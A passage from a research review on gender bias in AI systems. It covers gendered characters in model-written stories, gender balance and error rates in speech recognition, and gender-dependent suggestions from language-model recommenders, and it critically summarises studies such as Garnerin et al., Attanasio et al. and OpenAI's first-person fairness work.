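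(Gemini 2.5 was close to GPT-5.1, and Mistral Medium made only nine of its 4,200 animals female.)

Among the animals given a gender, 75% were masculine in the people's stories and 95% in the models'. A fairer comparison uses only the models' river stories, where 92% were masculine. The gap looks a lot like the amplification in LIGHT, but the people were volunteers who followed a data journalism site, and the models did not learn from their stories.

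Finkley and colleagues chose animals partly because they expected developers to have corrected gender bias in stories about doctors and flight attendants, but not in stories about animals such as bears. The results fit that expectation. OLMo 3, which leans towards women in stories about jobs, made 78% of its gendered animals masculine. But the researchers didn't give the models the same story with a human character, so the difference could also come from the wording of the prompts. They also speculate that developers encourage neutral language to avoid bias. If so, this has mostly removed feminine animals. Animals in the models' stories were masculine about as often as those in people's stories, but feminine only a sixth as often.

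GPT-5.1 wrote the most masculine stories of the six models, well above the older GPT-4o, so newer models from the same company are not necessarily more balanced. The researchers were still generating stories in December 2025, and models released since may behave differently.

### Whether amplification still occurs

For most assistants, nobody outside the company can tell whether the model copies or amplifies the gender skew in its training data. Measuring amplification requires comparing a model's output with that data, which the makers of GPT-5.1 and Claude do not publish. Researchers often compare the output with employment figures instead. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025), for instance, reports that image-generating models "amplify" bias because they show even more men in male-dominated jobs than labour statistics do. But the training images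 may have been just as skewed as the output, in which case the models copied the bias rather than amplifying it.

For the first OLMo, whose training data is open, the evidence suggests that the base model amplified the gender skew in its data and that the pattern reversed after additional training. A developer who builds a film recommender on a current chat model would therefore start with that model's existing biases, which could be stronger than any in ReDial's 11,348 conversations.

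Dinan's test would show how much gender skew ReDial adds to a model. Researchers would train a model on the recommenders' messages, sort the test conversations by the gendered words in the human reply, and count the gendered words in the model's replies. They would also need to run the same model before its training on ReDial, to separate ReDial's influence from that of the web. Since the films' casts may account for much of ReDial's skew, they should check whether the model uses "he" when it recommends a film about a woman.

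## Whose voices train speech recognition, and whom does it understand best?

In many collections of recorded speech, men do most of the talking, but speech recognisers are not consistently more accurate for men than for women. Which gender they recognise more accurately depends on the language, the recordings and the recogniser. In experiments that varied the gender balance of the training speech, leaving women out entirely sometimes made recognition of women much worse, while smaller imbalances had weak and irregular effects.

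Recognition errors affect every later step, so a user whose words are transcribed incorrectly may get a poor film suggestion even if the recommender is fair.

### Speakers and hours

*Gender Representation in French Broadcast Corpora and Its Impact on ASR Performance* (Garnerin, Rossato and Besacier, 2019) examines French radio and television recordings commonly used to train speech recognisers. Women were 33% of the 2,506 speakers in the 100-hour training set but had 23% of the speaking time.

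The two shares differ because the average man in these programmes spoke for 2.8 minutes and the average woman for 1.6. Presenters account for part of this gap. "Anchors" were speakers with more than 1% of both the turns and the speaking time in a programme. They made up fewer than 4% of the speakers but did 36% of the talking. Only 29% of the anchors were women, and female anchors spoke for 16 minutes on average, compared with 25 for male anchors. Men also spoke for longer than women among occasional speakers, such as guests.

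The hours of speech from each gender determine how much that gender's errors count in the average error that training reduces, while the number of speakers limits the variety of voices in the data. Training on fifty hours from one woman would probably improve recognition of other women's voices less than training on one hour from each of fifty women.

The gap between the two shares varies a good deal:

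| Collection | Women's share of speakers | Women's share of speech |
|---|---|---|
| French broadcasts | 33% | 23% of the time |
| Open collections that count utterances by gender | 52% | 34% of utterances |
| Indian English | 49% | 45% of recordings |
| French TEDx talks | 41% | 40% of the time |

The Indian English figures come from *SPIRE-SIES* (2023), and the TEDx figures from *A Study of Gender Impact in Self-supervised Models for Speech-to-Text Systems* (2022). The TEDx shares are nearly equal, probably because the speakers each give a talk of similar length, whereas a broadcast can have one presenter and dozens of guests who speak briefly.

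*Gender Representation in Open Source Speech Resources* (Garnerin, Rossato and Besacier, 2020) surveys 66 speech collections in 33 languages on OpenSLR, a website for free speech data. Women's share of utterances was only 34% because three collections contained very many male utterances. Without those three, utterances were split about evenly between women and men.

Overall, the survey found 3,050 women and 3,022 men, but the balance depended on where the speech came from. In collections recorded for the purpose, 53% of the speakers were women. In collections of existing speech, such as talks and broadcasts, the share was 47%, and it fell to 32% without LibriSpeech, a large set of audiobook recordings whose creators had deliberately balanced it. The 32% figure covers only 210 speakers in four small collections. Still, Garnerin and colleagues reasonably conclude that balance usually comes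 from controlling who takes part.

Common Voice, a collection run by the non-profit Mozilla, supports that view. Volunteers record sentences for it on a website, and in most languages far more of them are men than women. Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues (2024), in *Twists, Humps, and Pebbles*, counted the speakers in the development and test splits of version 16.0. In English there were 2,262 men, 476 women (17%) and 33 people who had chosen "other". Women made up 12% of speakers in Portuguese and 14% in German, but 48% in Catalan and 62% in Hungarian. Men outnumbered women in 16 of the 19 languages.

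These counts leave out anyone who did not state their gender, and stating it is optional according to *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026). If women skip the question more often than men, the true balance is less lopsided. The training split may also have a different balance.

### How often datasets record gender

Of the 66 collections in the OpenSLR survey, 24 (36%) gave no information about gender, and almost a fifth gave no information about the speakers at all. Forty-one listed the number of women and men, but only five gave the speaking time for each, so the researchers had to abandon their plan to compare speaking time across all the collections. For seven other collections, they worked out the speakers' gender themselves, sometimes by listening, and they acknowledge that this relied on stereotypes of how women and men sound. Newer collections were more likely to include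 gender, especially after 2017.

Reid and Williams (2023) found a higher rate in *Right the Docs*. Of the nine voice datasets whose documentation they studied, eight gave the speakers' gender, although two did so only in an accompanying paper. They picked the datasets to differ in purpose and origin, so the nine are not a random sample.

Other information was much rarer. Two of the nine datasets described the speakers' accents and one gave their ages. One of the 13 practitioners Reid and Williams interviewed had worked with a popular dataset for some time before noticing, by listening, that all its voices were North American. Without these details, gender gaps are harder to interpret, because a recogniser may do worse on a group of women due to their accents or ages.

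### French broadcasts

Researchers usually measure recognition with the word error rate:

word error rate = (substitutions + omissions + insertions) / number of words spoken

If someone says "find a funny film for tonight" and the recogniser transcribes it as "find funny films for tonight please", it has omitted "a", changed "film" to "films" and added "please". With three errors in six spoken words, the word error rate is 50%.

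Garnerin and colleagues trained a recogniser on their 100 hours of French broadcasts and tested it on another 70 hours. The average word error rate was 42.9% for women and 34.3% for men. The medians show where the difference arose:

| Median word error rate | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| All speakers | 29% | 25% |
| Anchors | 21% | 21% |
| Occasional speakers | 39% | 29% |
| Prepared speech, such as news | 18% | 21% |
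| Spontaneous speech, such as debates | 61% | 37% |

The recogniser was trained on more than three times as much male speech as female speech, but it transcribed news read by women no less accurately than news read by men. All the training speech was prepared. The recogniser was less accurate for women only on a kind of speech it had not been trained on, so the imbalance cannot fully explain the gap.

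The researchers suggest that the system compensated for the imbalance by adjusting to each speaker. It had plenty of speech from an anchor to adjust to, but very little from a guest who spoke for a minute. They left testing this, by switching the adjustment off, for later work. The gap also varied between programmes, and on some the system recognised women's speech more accurately than men's.

### Conflicting results in English

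In 2017 Rachael Tatman tested YouTube's automatic captions on videos in which 80 people from five English-speaking regions read out a list of words. Jimenez and Kern (2026) quote the error rates in *Dialect and Gender Bias in YouTube's Spanish Captioning System* as 51% for women and 37% for men. The gap was widest in New Zealand, at 60% for women and 27% for men. In Scotland the error rate was slightly lower for women (52%) than for men (55%). Each region had only about 16 speakers, so a few unusual speakers or poor microphones could change a regional figure considerably.

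A second study that year, by Tatman and Kasten, did not find the gap, as Garnerin and colleagues note. It tested YouTube's captions and Microsoft's Bing Speech on 39 Americans reading a short passage aloud, according to Ngueajio and Washington's 2022 review, *Hey ASR System! Why Aren't You More Inclusive?* In a passage, unlike a word list, the surrounding words can help a recogniser identify an unclear sound. That might explain the different result, but the study also used different speakers, all of them American.

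In 2020 Koenecke and colleagues tested speech recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded conversations with 73 Black and 42 white speakers. Contrary to Tatman's first result, the systems understood Black women much better than Black men, while error rates for white women and white men were similar. The racial gap was larger, with average error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. This gap remained when the two groups said identical phrases, which suggests that it comes from how the systems handle sound rather than vocabulary or grammar.

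Results conflict on how the type of speech affects the gender gap in recognition. Some suggest that systems recognize women less accurately than men on single words, equally well on read passages and more accurately in conversation. Researchers who found an advantage for women in conversation have suggested that men speak more informally and hesitate more. In the French results, however, women's disadvantage was greatest in spontaneous speech.

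The gender gap also depends on the recogniser. Jimenez and Kern reproduce results from a study of nine British and Irish dialects. For speakers from Belfast, Amazon's transcription service had an error rate of 56% for women and 34% for men, while Google's had 19% and 21%. A fault in the women's recordings alone would probably have raised both services' error rates for women.

Few studies have tested finished voice assistants. In one that Ngueajio and Washington describe, seven women and 13 men read Portuguese sentences to Apple's Siri and Google Assistant, and both assistants understood the women better. A sample this small is weak evidence about Portuguese speakers in general.

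### Whisper and SeamlessM4T in 19 languages

Attanasio and colleagues made the broadest comparison, testing two freely available multilingual speech recognisers, OpenAI's Whisper and Meta's SeamlessM4T, in 19 languages. Two of their three datasets, Common Voice and Fleurs, contain recordings of people reading sentences aloud in all 19. The third, VoxPopuli, contains speeches from the European Parliament in 11 of them.

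Some languages are much harder to transcribe than others, so the researchers measured the gap relative to men's error rate:

gap = 100 × (women's error rate − men's error rate) / men's error rate

If the error rate is 12% for women and 10% for men, the gap is 100 × (12 − 10) / 10 = 20. A positive gap means the recogniser is more accurate for men, and a negative gap means it is more accurate for women. The gap doesn't reflect the absolute size of the difference. Error rates of 2.4% and 2% also give a gap of 20, but few users would notice that difference.

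Men outnumber women in most of this data, so the researchers drew 1,000 random samples with equal numbers of recordings from each and averaged the error rates. They also kept the mix of speakers steady so that a few people with many recordings would not dominate. Most of the gaps between men and women were statistically significant, but drawing more samples from the same recordings adds no new speakers, so the size of a gap and whether it recurs in another dataset are better evidence than its significance.

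On average, women's error rate was about one percentage point higher than men's on Common Voice, about one point lower on Fleurs, and slightly lower on VoxPopuli. Gaps in individual languages varied far more than these averages, especially on Common Voice. Slovak had one of the larger gaps in men's favour, while Italian was close to equal. Even within one language, the same recogniser could have a lower error rate for women on one dataset and for men on another.

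Some of the variation may come from a few voices. Fleurs does not identify its speakers, so the researchers used software to group recordings that sounded like the same person. They found only four men and four women in the German recordings. One man with an unusual accent or a bad microphone could noticeably change the result for such a small group.

An average error rate can also obscure how often transcripts are unusable. Attanasio's team therefore calculated how many would be unusable if users tolerated an error rate of up to 20%. In the Arabic recordings from Fleurs, Whisper would have failed on 40% of women's recordings and half of men's. In Dutch, the failure rate would have been the same for women and men.

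### Neither pitch nor vocabulary explains the gaps

Women's voices are higher than men's on average, but Attanasio and colleagues found no consistent link between gender gaps in recognition and differences in pitch, loudness or speaking speed. They checked whether languages with larger differences between women's and men's speech also had larger recognition gaps. Four of the 18 comparisons were statistically significant, but they did not form a consistent pattern. With SeamlessM4T, for example, the correlation between speaking speed and the gap was positive on Fleurs (0.62) and negative on Common Voice (−0.51). For individual sentences, the three measures together explained on average only 3% of the variation in error rates.

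The researchers also tested whether vocabulary could explain the gaps in recognition between women and men. They counted types of words, such as nouns and verbs, as well as the names of people and places, which recognisers often get wrong. Women's and men's sentences differed in these counts in some of the datasets, but the differences were not significantly correlated with the gaps.

The researchers then examined the lists of numbers that Whisper produces from sound and then uses to generate text. For each language in Common Voice, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from these numbers whether the speaker was a woman or a man. The probes generally succeeded. In languages where they did so more easily, women's error rate tended to be lower relative to men's (a correlation of −0.65, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship).

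This is the strongest pattern in the study, but it rests on 19 languages, one recogniser and one dataset, and it does not show that the internal difference causes the gap. Women did relatively worse where gender was harder to detect in the internal numbers. Taken at face value, this correlation counts against the suggestion by Attanasio's team that developers might reduce disparities by making gender harder to detect. Someone would have to remove the gender information and measure the error rates again before recommending that approach as a remedy.

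Comparing the gaps with the gender balance of the training speech in each language would be a more direct check, but Attanasio's team could not do this because neither OpenAI nor Meta has published that balance.

### Speakers who chose "other"

Common Voice volunteers can choose a gender other than male or female, and five languages had enough recordings from volunteers who did so for a first comparison with men. A positive gap again means the recogniser recognised men's speech more accurately.

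| Gap compared with men | Catalan | German | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 5 | 37 | 0 | −2 | 5 |
| SeamlessM4T | 53 | 17 | 39 | 11 | −1 |

Several of these gaps are larger than most of those between women and men, and nearly all favour men. But the samples were small, ranging from 86 recordings in Spanish to eight in Catalan, so Attanasio and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. The two recognisers' results also differ sharply. In English, Whisper has no gap, while SeamlessM4T has one of 39. The group also combines people with different identities, who may not sound alike. The figures justify collecting more recordings, but they don't support an estimate of how well either system works for non-binary people.

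### Newer recognisers

Recent recognisers often use a large language model to write the transcript. Because such a model has learned mostly from standard written English, it might "correct" the speech of people who talk differently. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) tested five of these recognisers, three versions of Whisper and an older system without a language model.

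On English recordings from Common Voice, gender made little difference, with one gender's error rate at most 1.12 times the other's. On Fair-Speech, a dataset in which Americans read the same set of prompts, the newest models' error rates were about 1.5 to 2.4 times as high for men as for women. The gap was largest for Qwen3-ASR-0.6B, which had an overall error rate of 5.9%. If women and men had contributed equal amounts of speech, its error rate would be roughly 3.4% for women and 8.3% for men.

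Ginjala and colleagues think the gap appears in Fair-Speech because everyone reads the same sentences, so differences in wording cannot mask differences in sound. That is plausible, but the women and men could still differ in other ways, including race. All nine systems had their highest error rates on Black speakers. A larger version of the same model, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, had an error rate of 8.5% for Black speakers and 2.8% for white speakers. If a larger share of the men than of the women in Fair-Speech were Black, race would explain part of the gender gap. Comparing women and men within each ethnic group would show whether it does.

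Accent affected recognition accuracy far more than gender did on Common Voice. The largest version of Whisper had an error rate more than five times as high for the accent it recognised worst as for the one it recognised best. It often added words that Indian speakers had not said, and once transcribed "grow sea monkeys" as "go and see what happens".

*Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) also found similar error rates for women and men. It tested two systems that transcribe individual speech sounds instead of words, and neither gender had consistently lower error rates across three datasets. One of these was CORAAL, the source of Koenecke's team's recordings of Black speakers. The large gap between Black women and Black men in 2020 may therefore have depended on the commercial systems of the time or on how they turned sounds into words, though the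 two studies did not necessarily use the same recordings.

Jimenez and Kern tested YouTube's Spanish captions on seven Latin American dialects. The captions were most accurate for Puerto Rican women, with an error rate of 16%, and least accurate for Argentinian speakers, at 24%. Nine years earlier, Tatman had found YouTube's English captions less accurate for women than for men.

These tests measure only whether a system transcribes words correctly. An assistant that transcribes women and men perfectly could still answer them differently.

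### Changing the balance of the training speech

The direct way to test whether a gender imbalance in training data causes a gap in accuracy is to train versions of a recogniser on different mixtures of voices. Garnerin, Rossato and Besacier (2021) did this in *Investigating the Impact of Gender Representation in ASR Training Data*. They trained versions from scratch on 3,816 audiobook recordings from LibriSpeech, with women reading 30%, 50% or 70% of the recordings, depending on the version. They also trained one version only on women's voices and another only on men's, using 2,671 recordings for each.

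| Training recordings read by women | Error rate for women | Error rate for men |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (smaller set) | 14.7% | 9.1% |
| 30% | 10.9% | 8.3% |
| 50% | 11.0% | 9.1% |
| 70% | 9.6% | 8.3% |
| 100% (smaller set) | 10.9% | 12.7% |

When the training data included no women, women's error rate was more than 50% higher than men's, and when it included no men, men did worse. This is good evidence that the gender balance of training speech can affect how well a recogniser understands women and men.

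The effect is much weaker when women read between 30% and 70% of the training recordings. The difference in error rates between women and men was statistically significant only at 30%, and the error rate was still higher for women at 70%. Differences among the 40 people in the test may explain this, since some readers are harder to understand than others whatever their gender.

The choice of individual speakers mattered about as much. Garnerin and colleagues made two more training sets with equal numbers of recordings by women and men, but chose different readers for each. The overall error rates were 9.3% and 7.7%. This difference of 1.7 percentage points is about as large as the typical gap between women and men in these two versions. Retraining on identical data with a different random starting point made no significant difference.

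This finding casts doubt on a more precise recommendation in *Exploring Gender Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Technology* (ElGhazaly, Mirheidari and colleagues, 2025), which concluded that a 60–70% share of women in the training data offered the best compromise between accuracy and fairness. The researchers further trained a small version of Whisper on 11 sets of LibriSpeech recordings, with women's share rising from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. The overall error rate was lowest at 70%.

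The results from ElGhazaly's team vary too erratically to support an ideal percentage of women in the training set. Women's error rate was 9.1% with 60% women, 7.5% with 70% and 9.6% with 80%. The training sets also contained different readers and books, and the team report only one result for each percentage. Changing the readers at a fixed percentage might have changed the error rate just as much, as it did for Garnerin's team.

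The version trained further on men's speech alone is more informative. Before this training, Whisper's error rate was 11.7% for women and 9.1% for men. Afterwards it was 8.5% for women and 8.4% for men, so the gap almost disappeared. Whisper had already been trained on many hours of other speech, presumably including a lot by women, and the extra training probably helped mainly by adapting it to audiobooks. A developer who adapts an existing recogniser may therefore see a very different effect from one who trains a recogniser from scratch.

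### Skew in the first stage of training

Many recognisers now learn in two stages. In pre-training, they process large amounts of speech without transcripts. They then learn to transcribe from a smaller set of transcribed speech. *A Study of Gender Impact in Self-supervised Models for Speech-to-Text Systems* varied only the first stage. The researchers pre-trained French models on about 1,000 hours of either women's or men's speech, and compared them with an existing model pre-trained on a balanced mixture. All the models then learned to transcribe from the same 68 hours of speech, half by women and half by men.

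| Speech used in pre-training | Error rate for women | Error rate for men |
|---|---|---|
| Women only | 17.7% | 20.9% |
| Men only | 18.5% | 21.0% |
| Balanced | 13.0% | 15.3% |

The balanced model was the most accurate for both genders, but the relative gap between them hardly changed. The error rate was 14% to 18% higher for men than for women in all three cases, even when the model was pre-trained only on men's speech. The test recordings came from only ten people, and the four women among them may simply have been easier to transcribe. The balanced model had also gone through more rounds of pre-training, which may account for some of its lead, although the researchers believe the models are still comparable.

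In another set-up, the pre-trained part stayed fixed while a second system learned to transcribe, and the three models performed almost equally well. A skew in pre-training therefore does not always carry over to the finished recogniser.

### Making men's voices sound like women's

Recording more women is expensive, so Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2023), in *No Pitch Left Behind*, altered existing recordings instead. They trained recognisers on 504 hours of TED talks, in which men spoke about 70% of the segments. During training, software shifted the pitch and resonance of some voices towards values typical of the other gender. One version of the method balanced male and female voices completely, while another altered half the segments at random and left about 60% sounding male.

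The random version cut women's error rate on the larger test set from 8.5% to 7.7%, the headline relative improvement of 9.87%. But the original recogniser already had a higher error rate for men on that test set, at 10.8%. Men's rate fell only to 10.5%, so the method widened the gap.

The original recogniser, trained on mostly male speech, would have appeared biased against women on the smaller test set, where its error rates were 8.7% for women and 6.6% for men, but against men on the larger one. Fucci and colleagues suspect that accents caused the reversal, since the men in the larger set came from as far apart as Northern Europe and Kenya, while most of the women were native English speakers.

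## Do recommendation assistants suggest different things to women and men?

Recommendation assistants often do suggest different things to women and men, at least when they know almost nothing about the user except gender. When researchers told one language model only that a user was "a boy" or "a girl", action films made up 41% of the boy's list and 15% of the girl's. Tests that use longer, more realistic questions find much smaller differences. Nobody appears to have published such a test of a recommender trained on ReDial.

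### Whose ratings these systems learn from

GroupLens, a research lab at the University of Minnesota, runs the film recommendation site MovieLens and publishes some of its users' ratings. The MovieLens 1M release covers 6,040 people who joined in 2000 and records their gender. Of these users, 4,331 (72%) are men and 1,709 are women. The men also rated more films on average (174, compared with 144 for the women), so they gave 75% of the ratings.

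Li and colleagues trained ReDial's first ranking model on a later MovieLens release with 26 million ratings, which does not record users' gender. MovieLens-25M, which Ram and colleagues used at Google, does not record it either. MovieLens's membership may have changed a good deal since 2000, so the 72% figure is only weak evidence of whose ratings trained ReDial's first recommender.

A majority of that size can determine what an assistant recommends to everyone. Suppose a model has to predict how a new user will rate two films, with no information about that user. If training minimises the squared error, the best prediction for each film is the average of all its ratings.

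| | Men's average rating | Women's average rating | Prediction if men gave 75% of ratings | Prediction if men gave 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film A | 4 | 2 | 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 2 = 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Film B | 3 | 4.5 | 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 4.5 ≈ 3.4 | 3.75 |

With the unbalanced ratings, film A ranks first for everyone, including women, who on average rate it two and a half stars below film B. Film A's predicted rating is half a star too low for the average man and one and a half stars too high for the average woman.

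Real recommenders adjust to the individual. Someone who has rated 50 films has given plenty of evidence of their taste, so the overall average matters less. In a conversation, though, a user may have named only two or three films, so the predictions stay closer to the average.

In experiments on real ratings, men do not always benefit. Shen, Li and colleagues (2023) summarise several in *Towards understanding and mitigating unintended biases in language model-driven conversational recommendation*. In one, common algorithms worked better for men, which the researchers attributed to datasets in which most users are male. In another, recommending popular items served men better, while collaborative filtering, which relies on the ratings of people with similar tastes, served women better. In a third, some algorithms strengthened men's existing preferences for certain genres and others weakened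 them. The choice of algorithm can therefore matter as much as the balance of the data.

### A name in a restaurant request

Shen and colleagues also ran their own experiment, for which they built a simple restaurant recommender called LMRec. They used BERT, an older language model from Google, and Yelp reviews from seven North American cities. They trained the system to identify the restaurant a review described, with the restaurant's name blanked out. It learned this well. Shen, Li and colleagues (2022) report in *Unintended Bias in Language Model-driven Conversational Recommendation* that an earlier version ranked the right restaurant first for nearly half of the reviews it had not seen, in cities with 1,000 to 2,900 restaurants each.

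The researchers then wrote 18 requests, such as "Can you make a restaurant reservation for Amy?", and tried each with 87 first names that earlier studies had linked to Black or white women or men. They changed only the name and recorded the price level and type of the top 20 restaurants for every request.

Race had a large effect on price. Requests with a Black-associated name produced 69.5% of the suggestions at the cheapest of Yelp's four price levels, and requests with a white-associated name produced 30.5%. Gender had a weaker and less consistent effect. The gap between Black and white names followed the overall pattern for both men and women, except that race made no clear difference for women's names at the most expensive level.

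Gender showed up more clearly in the type of restaurant. The researchers compared how often a category appeared after each kind of name:

association = (share after men's names − share after women's names) / share after all names

If pubs made up 6% of the suggestions after men's names, 4% after women's and 5% overall, the score would be (6 − 4) / 5 = 0.4. Suggestions after white men's names included more bars, brewpubs and gastropubs. Suggestions after women's names included more bakeries and desserts, although white women's names had no strong link to any category.

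As in Liu and colleagues' test of dialogue models, the changed word may not refer to the user, since Amy could be a friend. The same applies to other requests, which mentioned relatives and their partners. "My brother and his boyfriend" led to more recommendations of gay bars than "my brother and his girlfriend", and nightlife overall was recommended more often when the relative was male.

The reviews may be partly responsible. Software that guesses gender from first names labelled between 56% and 86% of the names in the reviews as male, depending on the city and price level. But BERT already had associations with names before it processed any reviews, and the experiment doesn't separate the two sources. One could test this by blanking out the names in the training reviews but leaving them in the requests, because any remaining difference would have to come from BERT's earlier associations.

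To correct the bias, Shen and colleagues blanked out names, locations and words such as "girlfriend" in both the reviews and the requests. Two requests that differ only in a blanked word become identical, so this method was certain to remove the measured bias. It also hardly reduced accuracy, which was not guaranteed. Accuracy fell noticeably when the researchers blanked out the words only in the requests, because the system had learned from reviews that still contained them.

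This method would be harder to use in a film assistant. In a restaurant request, the name "Amy" has little to do with the food, but someone who asks for a film with Meryl Streep is stating a preference. The software would have to distinguish actors and characters from the user's friends.

### Films, songs, universities and products

Current language models can recommend things without special training. In *Revealing Potential Biases in LLM-Based Recommender Systems in the Cold Start Setting*, Andre, Dyer and colleagues (2025) tested models in a "cold start", when a system has no record of what the user likes. They gave the models a catalogue of 500 highly rated films, acclaimed songs or universities, and asked for the 20 that would best suit a user. Some requests described the user with a single attribute, such as gender or nationality, and a neutral version gave no description.

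The table shows how many action films were among the suggestions made using the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open model from Google.

| Description of the user | Action films among the suggestions |
|---|---|
| None | 35.0% |
| "a boy" | 40.5% |
| "a male" | 32.0% |
| "a girl" | 14.8% |
| "a female" | 18.0% |

That is about eight action films in a list of 20 for the boy and three for the girl. The lists for "a male" and "a female" differ in the same direction, so youth does not explain the gap. The neutral list is also much closer to the male lists than to the female ones, as if the default user were male. Each figure is an average over five runs, or about 100 suggestions, so the small differences between the neutral, "boy" and "male" lists could be due to chance. The drop for girls and women is much harder to explain by chance.

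For an overall score, Andre and colleagues measured how far each list differed from the neutral one:

divergence = 1 − (items on both lists / items on either list)

Two lists of 20 films with 12 in common contain 28 different films between them, so their divergence is 1 − 12/28 = 0.57. Across all the attributes, which include nationality and religion as well as gender, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 0.55 for films and universities and 0.27 for songs. These averages lack a baseline, because the benchmark does not report how much two neutral lists differ.

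Larger models were not reliably less biased by this measure. On films and songs, the 4-billion-parameter version diverged less than the 1-billion and 12-billion versions. The researchers suspect that the largest version gave more weight to the user's description, while the smallest had trouble following the instructions and keeping to the catalogue. A high score can therefore reflect either stereotyping or difficulty with the task. Meta's Llama 3.2 had a similar problem, sometimes listing the same song several times.

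The researchers also told the largest version that the user was an "action movie fan". The lists for different kinds of user then became more alike, and the change was especially large for "girl". This is encouraging, but the added information was about the genre in question. A weaker clue, such as one film the user had enjoyed, might narrow the gap less.

University suggestions have higher stakes. Shailya, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Where Should I Study?*, made up 360 students who differed only in gender, nationality and financial background, and asked three open models to name three universities and master's programmes for each. The models tended to suggest social sciences and development studies to women, engineering and computer science to men, and gender studies and social work to transgender students. (The profiles treat "transgender" as a third gender, although many transgender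 people are women or men.)

The basic version of the request did not mention what the student had studied. A real applicant for a master's degree would normally name a subject, and the stereotypes might then have less effect. The test is closer to the case of an undecided student who asks for ideas, and a list without engineering courses could influence that student most.

The most recent of these tests covers shopping. In *Gender and Race Bias in Consumer Product Recommendations by Large Language Models*, Xu, Potka and Thomo (2026) had GPT-4o list ten products for men, women and non-binary people of five racial groups, 225 lists in all. Words such as "shaver", "smartwatch" and "speaker" were typical of the lists for men, while "inclusive", "reusable" and "skincare" were typical of those for non-binary people.

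The paper is inconsistent about women. According to its text, headphones and smartwatches are typical of women and nothing is distinctive for men, but its table shows no distinctive words for women. The table is probably right, because the text's words for women are exactly those the paper lists for white people. A second method linked women with rugs and fragrance, and men with sneakers and the word "professional".

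This study is weak evidence of what an ordinary shopper would get, because the prompt named the group the products were for and had GPT-4o explain why people in that group would need them, which strongly encouraged tailoring. Even so, the lists differed less by gender than by race. A classifier could tell lists for different racial groups apart 98% of the time, but managed only 70% for gender, where guessing would give about 50%. Shen and colleagues had also found a larger effect for race than for gender in restaurant prices.

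### Answers to people's own questions

People rarely tell a chatbot their gender and nothing else. For a more realistic test in *Do LLMs Have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?*, Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025) collected 434 questions about education, jobs, investments and health from Reddit, Quora and the finance site MarketWatch. They made a male and a female version of each, for instance by changing "my brother" to "my sister", and sent both to four models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and a small version of DeepSeek-R1.

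They then measured how much information each answer contained. Their main measure was Shannon entropy, which is higher when a text uses many different words about equally often:

H = −Σ p(word) × log p(word)

Here p(word) is the word's share of the text. They also used two other measures of vocabulary variety, for a total of 48 comparisons between women's and men's answers across the models and topics. Only one was statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about two.

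That is good evidence that the models did not consistently give one gender more varied answers. They could still have given women and men different advice, because a list of "nurse, teacher, receptionist" has the same entropy as "engineer, pilot, surgeon".

An average can also hide differences that cancel out, so the researchers ran every question 50 times in each version. For GPT-4 Turbo, the share of questions with a significant difference stayed between 1% and 9%, close to the 5% that chance would produce. The share reached 31% for GPT-3.5 Turbo on jobs and 38% for Llama 3 on health. Prabhune and colleagues call such differences rare, but they don't seem rare in those two cases. Some of the health differences may be justified, however, because the questions covered conditions such as hair loss and thyroid disease, for which good advice can depend on a person's sex.

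The researchers also had another model, GPT-4o, judge which answer in each pair was more informative. It preferred the men's answers in 14 of 16 combinations of model and topic, and 81% of the time for Llama 3 on health. But GPT-4o always received the man's answer first, so a preference for whichever text came first would also favor the men's answers. Order alone does not easily explain why the share ranged from 44% to 81%. Repeating the test with the answers swapped would show how much the order contributed.

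The researchers' printed examples suggest how answers to women and men might differ in content. In one, Llama 3 gave higher median salaries in its job suggestions for a man. In others, models responded as if a single mother, but not a single father, was going through a hard time. The researchers chose these examples, so we can't tell from them how common such answers are.

As a remedy, the researchers had GPT-3.5 Turbo answer both versions of a question and merge the answers. The merged answer usually had higher entropy than either original. It would also include any idea the model had offered to only one gender, though a longer list is not always better advice.

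Companies can run such tests on a far larger scale. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), by Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI, examined whether ChatGPT's replies depend on the user's name, which it can remember from earlier chats. The researchers generated replies to real requests as if the user had a typically male or typically female name, then used a language model to classify whether the differences reflected harmful stereotypes. The rate was about 0.1% overall, and up to about 1% in some areas with older ChatGPT models. For gender, human raters agreed with the language model's classifications more than 90% of the time.

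In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked an older model to suggest five simple projects for "ECE". The model suggested projects in early childhood education when the user was called Jessica, and in electrical and computer engineering when the user was called William.

A rate of one in a thousand is low, but it means many replies in a product with hundreds of millions of users. It also includes only differences that the judge considered harmful. Recommending three action films instead of eight might not qualify, since neither list looks objectionable by itself and the pattern appears only when someone compares many lists.

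The low rates in real requests are compatible with the large gap in the film test, where the model was given only one word about the user. A person who explains a career problem in 130 words, the average length of the Reddit job questions, provides much better evidence than their gender. If this explanation is right, differences should be larger for short questions than for long ones. Researchers could check this with the questions that Prabhune and colleagues collected, because those from Quora are mostly short and those from MarketWatch average 266 words.

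### Popular films and the missing test of ReDial

Research on bias in ReDial-trained recommenders has focused on popularity bias, the tendency to suggest films that are already popular. *Improving Conversational Recommendation Systems via Bias Analysis and Language-Model-Enhanced Data Augmentation* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2023) found that the training conversations mention only 73% of the 6,112 films in the dataset. Only 27% of the films are mentioned more than five times, so a system has very little data to learn from about the rest.

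The researchers measured popularity bias in four recommenders, including ReDial's original one, with a score that rises when more of the suggested films are popular and when the popular ones rank higher. Less popularity bias did not always mean better suggestions, since a popular film is often a reasonable one to suggest. The most accurate system, KGSF, had a higher bias score than two of the less accurate ones.

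To give obscure films more exposure, Wang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write new conversations, each about a single film, and added some about less popular films to the training data. With a moderate number of additions, the original ReDial system included the right film in its top ten 2.2% of the time, up from 0.3%, and its popularity bias fell. With ten times as many additions, its accuracy dropped below its original level. KGSF improved slightly, from 4.1% to 4.6%.

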